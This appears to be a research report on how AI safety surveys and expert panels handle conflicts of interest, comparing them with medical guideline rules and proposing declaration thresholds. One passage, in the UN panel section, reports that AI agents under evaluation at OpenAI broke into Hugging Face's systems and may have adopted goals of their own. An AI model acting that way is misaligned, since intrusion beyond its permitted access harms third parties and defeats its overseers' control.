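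On the first question, about patients with kidney disease, 17 of the 18 unconflicted members and seven of the eight conflicted members voted to recommend the drugs conditionally. On the second, about patients with high blood pressure, two unconflicted members favoured the drugs and no conflicted member did. Three conflicted members chose the strongest vote against, compared with two unconflicted members. The result was similar on the third question, about heart failure, where half of the conflicted members chose the strongest vote against.

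The conflicted members knew that their votes would not count and would be analysed afterwards. Hisatome and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made these members stricter than usual to avoid suspicion. All 26 members could also take part in the same discussions, so the conflicted members could have influenced the others before anyone voted. Eight people are too few to show a modest effect, and several of the paper's authors had received money from drug companies. Still, the study shows that a conflicted expert won't always favour the product, which is a good reason not to discard someone's answers simply because they have a conflict.

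Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that the association might be strongest in opinion pieces because authors have more room for interpretation there than in a guideline with standard methods. A survey question about the probability of an AI catastrophe leaves at least as much room as an editorial about a drug. Employers could therefore influence answers to AI surveys more than conflicts of interest influence guidelines, but this is little more than a guess because the interval for opinion pieces is so wide.

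### Professional and intellectual interests

There is much less evidence on non-financial conflicts. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study that met their criteria, covering 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening (confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists often earn part of their income from screening, so this result does not isolate the effect of a non-financial interest. Lima and colleagues report that the same guidelines recommended routine screening more often when the lead author had recently published more on breast cancer.

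*Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) brings together studies of other kinds of judgement. In one, 16 researchers who had run studies of a hormone and prostate cancer and 20 specialists in research methods read the same meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) on the subject. Researchers who had published more on the hormone, or had published statistically significant results, interpreted the meta-analysis more favourably than the methods specialists did. Differences in what the two groups read can't explain the gap. But the researchers knew the field better and may have had good reasons for their confidence.

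Another study, which covered reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts, found that reviewers gave higher scores when they were closer to the authors in the co-authorship network. AI safety is a small field in which many experts have worked together, so a similar effect could occur when they rate each other's research areas. The effect could come from shared views rather than favouritism, since people often work together because they already agree about what good research looks like.

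Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues conclude that the evidence on non-financial interests consists mainly of a few observational studies of varying quality, which other researchers have rarely repeated. There is therefore no empirical answer to the biggest disagreement between the standards, which is whether someone with an intellectual conflict should lose their vote.

### Declarations checked against payment records

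Conflict-of-interest rules can only work if organisers know about people's interests. This can be checked in Denmark, where doctors need official permission to work for a drug company and the authorities publish a list of those who have it. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) compared this list with 45 guidelines from Danish medical societies. Of 254 authors, 135 (53 percent) had worked with a drug company in the previous three years or held shares in one. Forty-three of the guidelines had at least one author with such a tie, but only one guideline declared any.

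Most of these authors had not broken a rule, because only six of the 14 societies had a manual for writing guidelines, and none of the manuals had a policy on conflicts. Bindslev and colleagues counted ties to any drug company, even if its products had nothing to do with the guideline, so in the terms used here some of the 135 may have had an interest but not a conflict. But the list left out one-off speaking fees and conference expenses, and it dropped ties once they ended. A search for further information on 30 apparently unconflicted authors found past ties for three.

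More recent figures from Spain are hardly better. Martín-Benlloch, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, in *Financial conflicts of interest among authors of clinical practice guidelines in Spain*, checked 60 guidelines published between 2017 and 2023 against the payments that drug companies report on their websites. The guidelines had 704 authors, some of whom worked on several, for 810 authorships in total. The declaration was reliable in 137 of these (16.9 percent). In 430 (53.1 percent), it was missing or inaccurate even though the author had previously received payments. Most of the rest could not be verified.

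In 271 of the 430 cases, the guideline contained no declaration for the author. In 85, the author declared no conflicts, and in 74 the author declared less than the companies had reported. Only the last two groups clearly involve a false or incomplete statement by an individual. The first group often involves societies that published no declarations for anyone, such as the Spanish Society of Neurology, whose guidelines account for 162 of the 810 cases.

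Guideline coordinators, who have the most influence, had no published declaration in 34 of 43 cases (79 percent), compared with 45 percent for other authors. The sponsoring body seems to make a large difference. In the health ministry's psychiatry guidelines, Martín-Benlloch and colleagues found no inaccurate declarations among 87 cases, and only three authors had no declaration.

### Organisations that break their own rules

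Declared conflicts can still go unmanaged. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry* (Campsall, Colizza and colleagues, 2016) covers 95 organisations that had produced 290 guidelines on a US database in 2012. Sixty of them described their procedures in a survey, and 41 said that most members of a guideline panel must have no conflicts. Yet 25 of those 41 (61 percent) had published a guideline in which most members declared financial ties to biomedical companies. Nine of the 55 organisations that said they published members' conflicts had issued a guideline without any declarations. Only 15 of the 60 had a procedure for dealing with breaches.

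Some of these cases may not be breaches. The guidelines dated from 2012, but the survey ran from December 2013 to April 2014, so an organisation could have adopted its rule after publishing the guideline. A member's tie might also have been unrelated to the guideline's subject. Even so, timing and irrelevant ties are unlikely to account for all 25.

The organisations were far worse at declaring their own finances. Sixty of the 95 received money from biomedical companies, but only four of the 290 guidelines included any statement about the organisation's financial ties. An AI safety nonprofit that carefully collects declarations from its survey participants could easily fail to declare its own donors.

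*Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Davis and Clayton, 2021) checked written policies against seven parts of the Institute of Medicine's standards. Of 46 organisations that had published at least five guidelines in 2018 and 2019, 36 had a public policy covering conflicts of interest in guidelines. One policy met all seven parts, and 31 met four or fewer.

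| Part of the Institute of Medicine's standards | Policies that met it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Written declarations before selection | 33 |
| Reporting and discussion of conflicts before work starts | 28 |
| Conflicted members a minority | 16 |
| No conflicted chair or co-chair | 15 |
| No conflicted members where possible | 11 |
| Sale of investments and withdrawal from company roles | 6 |
| Each member explains how their conflict could affect the work | 2 |

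Most organisations had therefore adopted the rules for collecting information from people, but far fewer had adopted those restricting what people may do. Seventeen of the 36 policies gave no method for managing members' known conflicts.

Brems and colleagues then checked up to five guidelines from each organisation. Of the 16 organisations with a majority rule, 12 broke it at least once, and 10 of the 15 with a rule against conflicted chairs broke that rule. Nine of the ten professional societies with the chair rule broke it, and the tenth didn't say who its chairs were. Three of the four government bodies with the rule kept it in every guideline checked. Brems and colleagues counted every commercial tie that members declared, whether or not the organisation considered it relevant, which may exaggerate the number of breaches. Any undeclared ties would lead to an undercount.

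Organisations have made some progress. An earlier study with a similar method found that only 48 percent of organisations had a policy, and more than half of those policies met none of the seven parts. In the later study, 78 percent had a policy, and only two policies met none of the parts.

WHO guidelines report declarations of interest more consistently than they report how WHO handled conflicts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines*, examined 178 guidelines approved between 2007 and November 2016. Of these, 89 percent reported that outside contributors had declared their interests. About a sixth of those didn't report whether the declarations had revealed any conflicts. Many guidelines also didn't explain how WHO had assessed or managed conflicts, so a reader could learn that an expert had one without learning whether that expert had voted.

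Weak compliance matters more if the rules affect recommendations, and Campsall and colleagues found signs that they might. They listed 18 possible procedures for managing conflicts and counted how many each organisation reported using. Each additional procedure was associated with 9 percent fewer positive recommendations about patented products in an organisation's guidelines, and 32 percent more negative ones. The number of positive recommendations about medical products in general didn't change. Companies have the most money at stake in patented products, so this is the pattern one would expect if the rules reduced commercial influence. But organisations with more procedures may also cover different diseases or use stricter methods overall, which could explain the difference.

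### Comparing AI experts by employer

These medical figures can't be used to estimate how much employment shifts answers in AI surveys. It was clear in the drug studies which answer would benefit the company, but in AI it often isn't. An employee of a frontier developer might play down the risk of catastrophe because a high estimate could lead to regulation. Or they might emphasise the risk because it makes the technology seem powerful, or because costly safety rules would be harder on smaller competitors. Survey teams should write down which answers would benefit which employers before they look at the data, since afterwards they could explain almost any difference as self-interest.

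Suppose a survey finds that developers' staff rate a catastrophe as less likely than academics do. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Bias.** Their salaries, shares or loyalty to colleagues have influenced their judgement.
- **Selection.** People who think a catastrophe is likely may refuse to work for a developer, so the two groups already differed before anyone was hired. The people who choose to answer the survey may also be unusual for their employer.
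- **Better information.** Staff may have seen unpublished safety tests that give them good reason to be less worried.

Comparing answers by employer can't distinguish between these explanations. Surveying the same people before and after they change jobs would help detect selection, because a later salary can't have caused a view someone already held as a student. But a change of view after joining a company could still come from what the person learned there.

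A Delphi study like the one by Saeri and colleagues can partly test whether developers' staff and academics disagree because they have different information, since participants read each other's reasons between rounds. If the gap between the two groups then shrinks, unequal knowledge probably caused some of it. But the gap may also shrink because some participants move towards the majority, or persist because staff can't share confidential results in written comments.

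A third approach is to compare questions on which the employer has a lot at stake with questions on which it has little. If developers' staff differ from academics by the same amount on both, a difference in general outlook is more likely than commercial bias. A gap that appears only where the developer stands to gain would be stronger evidence of bias, but not proof, because staff often know most about the questions that affect their employer.

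All of these comparisons need many more people than most expert surveys have. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference the size of the one in advisory committee votes, 60 versus 68 percent, a survey would need about 560 people in each group. With 25 in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 27 percentage points. Only 43 people in total described their background in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. If a survey of that size found no significant difference between employers, the bias could still be several times larger than the one in the committee votes.

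## How AI surveys and expert panels handle conflicts now

AI surveys and expert panels range from anonymous surveys without declarations of interest to a European panel that publishes one for every member. Each can be compared with the medical rules on what participants declared, who had to stay out, who led the work and who paid for it.

### Experts who rate their own field

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and listed key publications for each. They recruited mainly from these publications, inviting the first authors and some co-authors, but also invited other specialists they found through literature searches and recommendations. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 rated at least one area. Responses were anonymous, questions about background were optional, and O'Brien and colleagues describe no step for declaring interests.

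This is a good way to find people who know a subject, but it means many of the raters had an intellectual conflict by WHO's standards. A guideline panel recruited this way would consist mostly of people who had run the trials under review.

The response rate of 10.3 percent may make this worse. Researchers who badly want their area funded have more reason than others to answer a survey meant for funders. Nobody can check whether they answered at a higher rate, because the answers are anonymous and the other 462 people did not respond.

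Of the survey's 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a score of 4 or more out of 5 for both importance and what $10 million could achieve. This optimism looks like a weaker signal for funders than O'Brien and colleagues suggest when they call it strong. People who have spent years on a research area usually think that it matters and that more money would help, and specialists in most sciences would probably answer the same way. The comparisons between areas are more informative, because if everyone is equally generous to their own field, all the scores rise but their order stays the same.

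About 15 specialists also influenced which areas were on the list by suggesting additions, removals and changes before the survey opened. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own choices at this stage may have introduced bias. In medicine, the people who choose a guideline's questions are usually panel members, so they have to declare their interests.

The survey's leaders had weaker ties to the companies than some participants did. Three of the eight authors worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and none listed a frontier developer as their affiliation.

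### What anonymity and averaging can do

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues includes a statement on competing interests, in which the five core team members declare none. One sentence covers the other authors, many of whom were also panellists. It states that some of them "may hold positions" in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, but doesn't identify the people or the organisations.

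Saeri and colleagues give two reasons why the experts' competing interests should not matter much. They collected the experts' answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, which they argue limits the influence of individual interests. They also say that no author with competing interests helped to design the study or analyse the findings, although the paper credits all the panellist authors with reviewing and editing the text.

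Anonymity lets a developer's employee put a high probability on catastrophe without a manager finding out, but it doesn't change the employee's interests.

Anonymous answers also don't prevent panellists from disclosing their interests. The paper names most of the panellists, either as authors, with their affiliations, or in the acknowledgements. Saeri and colleagues could have listed these panellists' interests beside their names without revealing anyone's ratings.

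The argument about aggregation holds for independent errors but not for a shared bias. Suppose each expert's estimate differs from the best available answer by an independent error of typical size σ, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose also that a fraction *f* of the panel have similar interests, which shift their estimates by a further *b* percentage points in the same direction. Averaging *n* experts' estimates reduces the typical effect of the independent errors to σ/√*n*, but the shared bias moves the average by *f* × *b*, regardless of *n*.

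For example, let the typical independent error be 10 percentage points, and let 40 percent of the panel lean 5 points too low.

| Number of experts | Typical random error in the average | Error from the shared lean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 points | 2 points |
| 200 | 0.7 points | 2 points |
| 2,000 | 0.2 points | 2 points |

Recruiting more of the same kinds of people therefore makes the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. In the Delphi study, the average probability that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4. That interval reflects how much the experts differed but doesn't account for any bias they shared.

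Averaging protects against one person with an unusual interest. If 100 people rate a risk and one shifts their answer by 20 points, the average moves by 0.2 points. Averaging gave much less protection in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, where the top-ranked area received only three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

Opposing biases can also cancel out, as they might on a panel that includes both developers' staff who fear regulation and campaigners who want it. However, the two groups would have to be about equally large and equally biased, and organisers can't judge whether a panel is balanced if they haven't asked about interests. The Delphi rounds could even spread a bias if participants with no stake move towards the group's answers, though they might not move if the written reasons for those answers are weak.

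A shared lean affects some results more than others. If it raised the estimates for all 24 risks equally, their order would stay the same. But Saeri and colleagues' best-known finding is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a business-as-usual scenario. They warn that small changes in how they defined the levels of harm could push some risks across the 10 percent line. A small shared lean could do the same, which would change the count.

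The questions about responsibility seem even more exposed to conflicts of interest. The panel assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to general-purpose AI developers, governments and other governance bodies. People who work for those developers have a reason to resist that answer, while people who work for companies that only use AI have a reason to welcome it.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study, is one of those companies. It also reviewed the design, which the Institute of Medicine's standard would not have allowed. Saeri and colleagues report that the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. The panel rated finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, so the bank had an interest in several of the questions. Nothing suggests that it used its review to favour itself, and anyone can reanalyse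 the public data. But commenting on the design can affect which questions experts get, and reanalysis cannot correct that.

### Disclosure by authors who could profit

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contains the most candid conflict-of-interest declaration. Its agenda covers protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, and protecting everyone else from attacks that use AI. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society took part in interviews and a workshop, and ranked possible projects by importance and cost-effectiveness. Specialists then wrote a section on each priority.

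Three of the authors, including the first, work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models for frontier developers and governments. Two of them are co-founders and part-owners. The disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market and states that the company's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author did the work while at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, and is now chief operating officer of Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The statement also lists the recommendations that could help that company.

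Readers can compare these lists with the rankings. Five of the ten priorities with the highest importance scores match a recommendation that the statement links to one of the two companies:

- permission frameworks for AI agents (3rd);
- public-private partnerships on AI security (6th);
- assessment and auditing protocols (7th);
- formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has certain security properties (9th);
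- a risk management framework for AI agents (10th).

Specifications for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular sells red-teaming. This overlap doesn't show bias, because the participants supplied the rankings and companies tend to set up in areas that specialists already consider important. But few readers would have thought to look for the overlap without the disclosure.

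The paper also went through RAND's peer review. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the disclosure statement first. They had to judge whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the conflicted parties, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. None of the reports on the other elicitations discussed here describes a similar check. The main weakness of RAND's review is that it came after the interviews, so the reviewers could have criticised a slanted question but couldn't have asked a better one. Medical standards would instead have kept people with a financial stake from leading the project.

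Even this disclosure omits another author's employer, Palo Alto Networks, which sells cybersecurity products and could also gain from more spending on AI security. The company does appear on the title page.

### Developers' employees in an individual capacity

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The 14-member steering committee has a member from the developers' Frontier Model Forum and another from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

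The list of contributors gives each person's affiliation and includes a notice that they express their views as individuals, and that these views don't necessarily reflect those of their organisations. The notice is useful to an employer who might not want to be tied to every sentence, but it doesn't change what the employee stands to gain. WHO instead treats company employees as spokespeople for the company and keeps them out of final decisions.

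An affiliation can also leave out interests that a declaration would cover. Jaan Tallinn is listed only under the Future of Life Institute, but he also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives him an obvious interest in a list of research priorities.

Although developers took part, the document does not simply suit them. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives and are held to account. The steering committee included both critics and people from industry, which gave the project some of the balance that the Guidelines International Network recommends. A consensus can still leave out priorities that one group refuses to accept, and readers rarely notice the omission.

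### The European Union's panel

Official bodies have done more than the elicitations to put rules in writing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 experts to help enforce the EU's AI Act. The panel can formally alert the European Commission's AI Office to dangers from a general-purpose model if a simple majority of members agrees.

During their two-year term, members can't be employees of any AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. When they apply, they declare their own interests and relevant circumstances of close family members. They update the declaration before appointment and whenever something changes. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations and the members' CVs, and is responsible for identifying and managing conflicts. The Commission considers possible conflicts when it assigns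 members to a task. The AI Office can dismiss members who break the rules.

The European Commission has filled all 60 places, mostly with academics, and has published the members' biographies and declarations online. This is evidence that enough experts without ties to developers can be found, though people who run AI studies often assume otherwise. The Commission managed it even though no country could have more than three members. However, it could offer a prestigious role and payment for some tasks, while an ordinary survey team can offer much less.

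The ban on employment and contracts leaves several interests untouched:

- **Past employment.** The ban applies only during the term, so someone could leave a developer one month and join the panel the next. NICE asks about the previous 12 months.
- **Shares.** The regulation doesn't list shareholding among the ties that rule a person out, although members would have to declare shares that could compromise their independence.
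- **The employer's income.** The ban covers the expert's own contracts. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI is a member, and FAR.AI's supporters include a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum. That is an institutional interest, which the ban doesn't reach and only a declaration would bring out.

The regulation also sets no stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the chair than for other members. The members recommend a chair from among themselves, and the Commission appoints one. The regulation leaves voting to the panel's rules of procedure, so it does not itself stop a member with a conflict from voting on an alert. The AI Office uses the panel's advice and also helps to oversee its members' conflicts, because it provides the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre.

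The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, thinks that managing conflicts on this panel is hopeless. Its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. It also warns that providers will be able to challenge decisions successfully if the panel isn't objectively impartial, as happened in a recent pharmaceuticals case. The legal risk is a strong reason for careful rules, because a developer could use a poorly handled conflict to escape a justified decision. The argument about funding is too broad, because disqualifying everyone at a university that receives any industry money would deprive the panel of much of the expertise it needs to question developers.

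### The United Nations' panel

The UN also has a 40-member AI panel, but its conflict-of-interest rules are much less extensive. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when they are nominated, and members to keep doing so after appointment. No more than two members can share an affiliation. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it has no rules on recusal.

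It doesn't keep out developers' employees either. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists a research leader at Google DeepMind, a research director at Meta, the head of a Microsoft laboratory, the chief scientist of Salesforce and a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. The United Nations nevertheless described the members in July 2026 as "independent of any government, company or institution". They serve in a personal capacity, but a person can't be independent, in the sense the medical rules intend, of a company that pays their salary.

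Before the panel began work, Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest concerning an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that negotiators disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel but widely agreed on protecting it from big technology companies. They could not agree on detailed operating rules, so the resolution leaves the panel to write its own. For the UN's older scientific panels on climate and biodiversity, a plenary of member states set the rules, including a conflict-of-interest policy.

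The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July. According to its disclaimer, the report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions.

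Tucker and colleagues object that readers can't check whether anyone has captured the panel, though they don't claim that anyone has. They note that the report gives the most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's best-known members also study. Without an account of how the panel chose what to cover, readers can't tell whether it judged these topics most important or simply had many members who study them. The same problem arose with O'Brien and colleagues' raters, but this panel advises every government in the world.

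Tucker and colleagues recommend published declarations, a standing conflict-of-interest committee, recusal rules, and pooled funding that doesn't tie a donor to a particular output. Of the three existing models they compare, they prefer the European Medicines Agency's searchable database of individual declarations. In the other two, WHO discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. They disclose that their co-author Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the AI panel.

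The UN has answered the part of this criticism that concerns interference by the UN itself. Its *FAQ* states that the secretariat doesn't direct the panel's scientific work and that the panel's findings need no UN approval. The *FAQ* also repeats that members must disclose their interests, but it describes no committee, recusal rule or public register.

The matter became more pressing in September, when the panel assessed an incident involving OpenAI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Google DeepMind and Meta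 compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft is a major investor in it. A guideline panel would have required employees of all three to leave the room. The announcement does not say whether any members recused themselves.

Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* on the panel's links to donors who had financed the companies it assesses. A link through a donor is usually weaker than a salary, but the panel could have dealt with both by publishing its members' interests before journalists asked.

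### The same experts on several panels

Some experts appear in more than one of these projects. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel, belongs to the EU panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, the chair and vice-chair of the EU panel, and Aleksandra Korolova of the UN panel co-wrote Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study.

Overlap in membership is hard to avoid in a small field, and it isn't improper. But if two panels agree on a priority, some of the agreement may come from the same people giving the same opinion twice. Experts who have publicly endorsed priorities in one project also have an intellectual interest when they judge those priorities again in the next. None of the arrangements described here includes a specific question about earlier panels and surveys.

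### Current practice against the medical rules

The table compares each project with the main requirements for guideline panels.

| Project | Declarations | Exclusion and recusal | Leadership | Organiser or funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical standards | Everyone declares before selection; several bodies publish the results | Conflicted members are a minority, and some can't vote | Chair has no conflicts, with limited exceptions | Funder has no role in the content |
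| O'Brien and colleagues | No step described | None; experts rate their own areas | No author lists a frontier developer as affiliation | Think tank staff and outside researchers ran it |
| Saeri and colleagues | Core team declares no interests; panellists' interests not itemised | Authors with competing interests kept out of design and analysis, but free to rate | Core team without declared interests | A bank paid and reviewed the design |
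| Gekker and colleagues | Detailed and public, with one apparent gap | None; unconflicted reviewers checked the paper afterwards | First author and one of two senior authors work for a company that could profit | Irregular and RAND staff designed and wrote it |
| Casper and Mindermann | Affiliations only | None; developers' staff contribute as individuals | Academics and a nonprofit led the writing; an industry body has a seat on the steering committee | Singapore organised the meeting |
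| EU panel | Public, and updated when interests change | No employees or contractors of AI providers; conflicts considered for each task | Same rules for the chair as for members | The Commission pays for tasks that the AI Office requests |
| UN panel | Required but unpublished | No rule in the founding resolution; developers' staff are members | Members elect two co-chairs; no extra conflict rule | Three governments and a private fund; amounts not given in the preliminary report |

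## Collecting declarations from AI safety experts

Several of the AI projects above published little about their participants beyond their affiliations. This leaves out most of what a declaration of interests would reveal, such as shares kept from an earlier job, free computing power, and contracts that restrict criticism. Medical forms cover some of these ties, but survey teams in AI safety will have to add questions about the rest.

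### How common ties to industry are

The best count of company affiliations comes from natural language processing, the branch of AI research that deals with text and speech. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) labelled the authors' affiliations in 58,687 papers from the field's main venues. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65 percent of the papers. The yearly share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024.

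Bosten and Kleinberg count every such paper as a conflict of interest. In the terms used here, many of them show only an interest, because the employer may have nothing to gain from a paper on a subject like Finnish grammar. But affiliations don't reveal grants, shares, computing credits or past jobs, so the proportion of papers with some tie to industry is probably higher. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which most academic computer scientists had at some point taken money from, or worked for, a big technology company. Because the study's figure covers whole careers, it is a poor guide to how many depend on a company now.

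Undeclared ties are harder to count. The association behind the language-processing venues doesn't require authors to state their conflicts. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who have received its open awards or fellowships, but only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledge Meta's funding. This suggests under-reporting but doesn't give a rate, since each recipient may have written several papers or none.

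Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that some authors disclosed company funding but declared no competing interests. They attributed this to the field's habits rather than to deceit. A declaration form should therefore contain factual questions, such as who paid for the expert's research, and someone other than the expert should decide whether the answers amount to a conflict.

Casper and colleagues describe an article calling for "evidence-based" AI regulation that didn't mention company roles held by five of its 17 authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them. The case shows that a correct university affiliation can hide an interest that most readers would want to know about, though one article can't show how common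 this is.

### Two forms to start from

The Guidelines International Network's form is a good medical model, and a copy completed by the network's chair is public. *Declaration of Interests* (Schünemann, 2024) has one table for consulting, advisory boards, grants, patents and shares in the current year and the previous three calendar years. Another table covers indirect interests, including memberships, research interests, any academic "school" the person belongs to, and relatives who represent health companies.

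The form ends with an open question about anything else that might seem to affect the person's objectivity. Schünemann used it to disclose that he helps develop GRADEpro, the official software for applying GRADE, and gives unpaid advice to the company that programs it. His answers to the other questions might easily have left this out.

The form also has a column where people judge whether each indirect interest is relevant to the network's work, and a box for a reviewer's verdict. Both are blank in the public copy. An AI survey needs the reviewer but could drop the column, since people tend to think their own interests matter less than their colleagues' do.

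The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) includes a declaration of interests form written for AI experts, with guidance. Most questions go back five years. They cover jobs, unpaid posts, advisory roles, research support to the expert or their research organisation, and testimony given on someone's behalf. Applicants also declare patents and any current investments worth more than €10,000 in one company or carrying at least 5 percent of its votes. They declare relevant interests of a partner, parent or child as well.

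The guidance tells applicants that a "yes" doesn't automatically disqualify them, though the panel's separate ban on employees of AI providers still applies. That reassurance is worth copying because people who expect a "yes" to exclude them have a reason to answer "no". The Commission also checks public information such as publications, and it publishes members' forms in a way that keeps them out of search results.

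Neither form mentions unvested shares, job applications or agreements that restrict criticism. The EU form covers non-monetary research support, which should include computing credits, but an applicant might not think of early access to a model as support. The EU form also has no direct question about whether the applicant has written a research agenda that the panel will assess.

### Thresholds for AI-specific interests

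The table proposes when an expert should declare each tie. "Three years" means the current calendar year and the three before it, as on the Guidelines International Network's form.

| Interest | Declare if | Look-back |
|---|---|---|
| Employment or consulting | A developer paid any amount | Three years |
| Shares and options, vested or unvested | Any amount in a private developer; over $5,000 in a listed one | Current holdings |
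| Company grants | Over $5,000 to the person or their research group | Three years |
| Computing credits | Over $5,000 at list price | Three years |
| Privileged model access | Ordinary customers can't buy the same access | 12 months |
| Paid evaluation work | The person worked on the contract, or it provided over 10 percent of their employer's income | Three years |
| Philanthropic grants | A funder with ties to a developer pays over 10 percent of the person's salary or group's budget | 12 months |
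| Expected employment | The person has applied, interviewed or discussed an offer | 12 months |
| Confidentiality and non-disparagement | A term restricts comment on a developer or lets it review publications | Anything still in force |
| Family and household | A partner, parent, child or housemate works for a developer or holds shares above the threshold | Current |
| Authorship | The person proposed an item under review, mainly works on it, or has publicly ranked it before | Five years |

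No study shows where these lines should be. The $5,000 figure is WHO's threshold for investments.

If experts must declare pay and shares of any value, they will list some trivial speaking fees, but listing a fee takes less time than deciding whether it matters. A three-year lookback period is a compromise between NICE's 12 months, which would miss someone who left a developer 18 months ago, and the EU's five years, which would include many ties that no longer matter.

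Experts should declare all their shares in private companies, because these are hard to value and can rise quickly. People may object that this exposes their wealth, so the form should ask for values in broad bands, and the answers should be kept confidential. The form should mention unvested shares explicitly, because someone could honestly think they don't yet own shares they will receive only if they stay at the company for a set time. Unvested shares may also influence a person more than vested ones, since a dismissed employee usually loses them.

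It is sensible to ask experts to declare grants and computing given to their research group, but not gifts to the wider university. The Guidelines International Network leaves out grants to an institution if the person has no say in how it uses the money. Under that rule, a junior researcher whose whole laboratory depends on one company would not have to declare the company's funding. But if experts had to declare every gift to their university, thousands of its staff would have the same donation to declare. Organisers can look up these larger donations themselves.

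The list price of computing credits overstates what they cost a developer, and researchers may not know the figure. But an experiment may be impossible without the computing power, so credits can matter more to a researcher than travel funding of the same value. The form should also record whether any researcher could apply for the credits, since an open scheme gives a company less power to reward researchers who are friendly to it.

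Some philanthropic funders of AI safety work have ties to AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation's tie is easy to spot because it owns part of OpenAI. Other ties are less direct. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. This doesn't show that Coefficient Giving favours Anthropic, and few grantees would think to declare it. Organisers should therefore list the funders with ties to developers and let participants tick the ones that support them.

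Readers could see from the declarations how much of a panel relies on one funder, even if almost everyone at a safety nonprofit ticked the same box and the answers were useless for choosing between those experts.

**Expected employment.** A researcher who is interviewing at a developer has a strong reason not to offend it and a strong reason to keep the interview secret from their current employer, so their answer to this question should never appear beside their name. Limiting the question to applications and discussions about a job misses students who only hope for one, but such hopes are too vague to declare.

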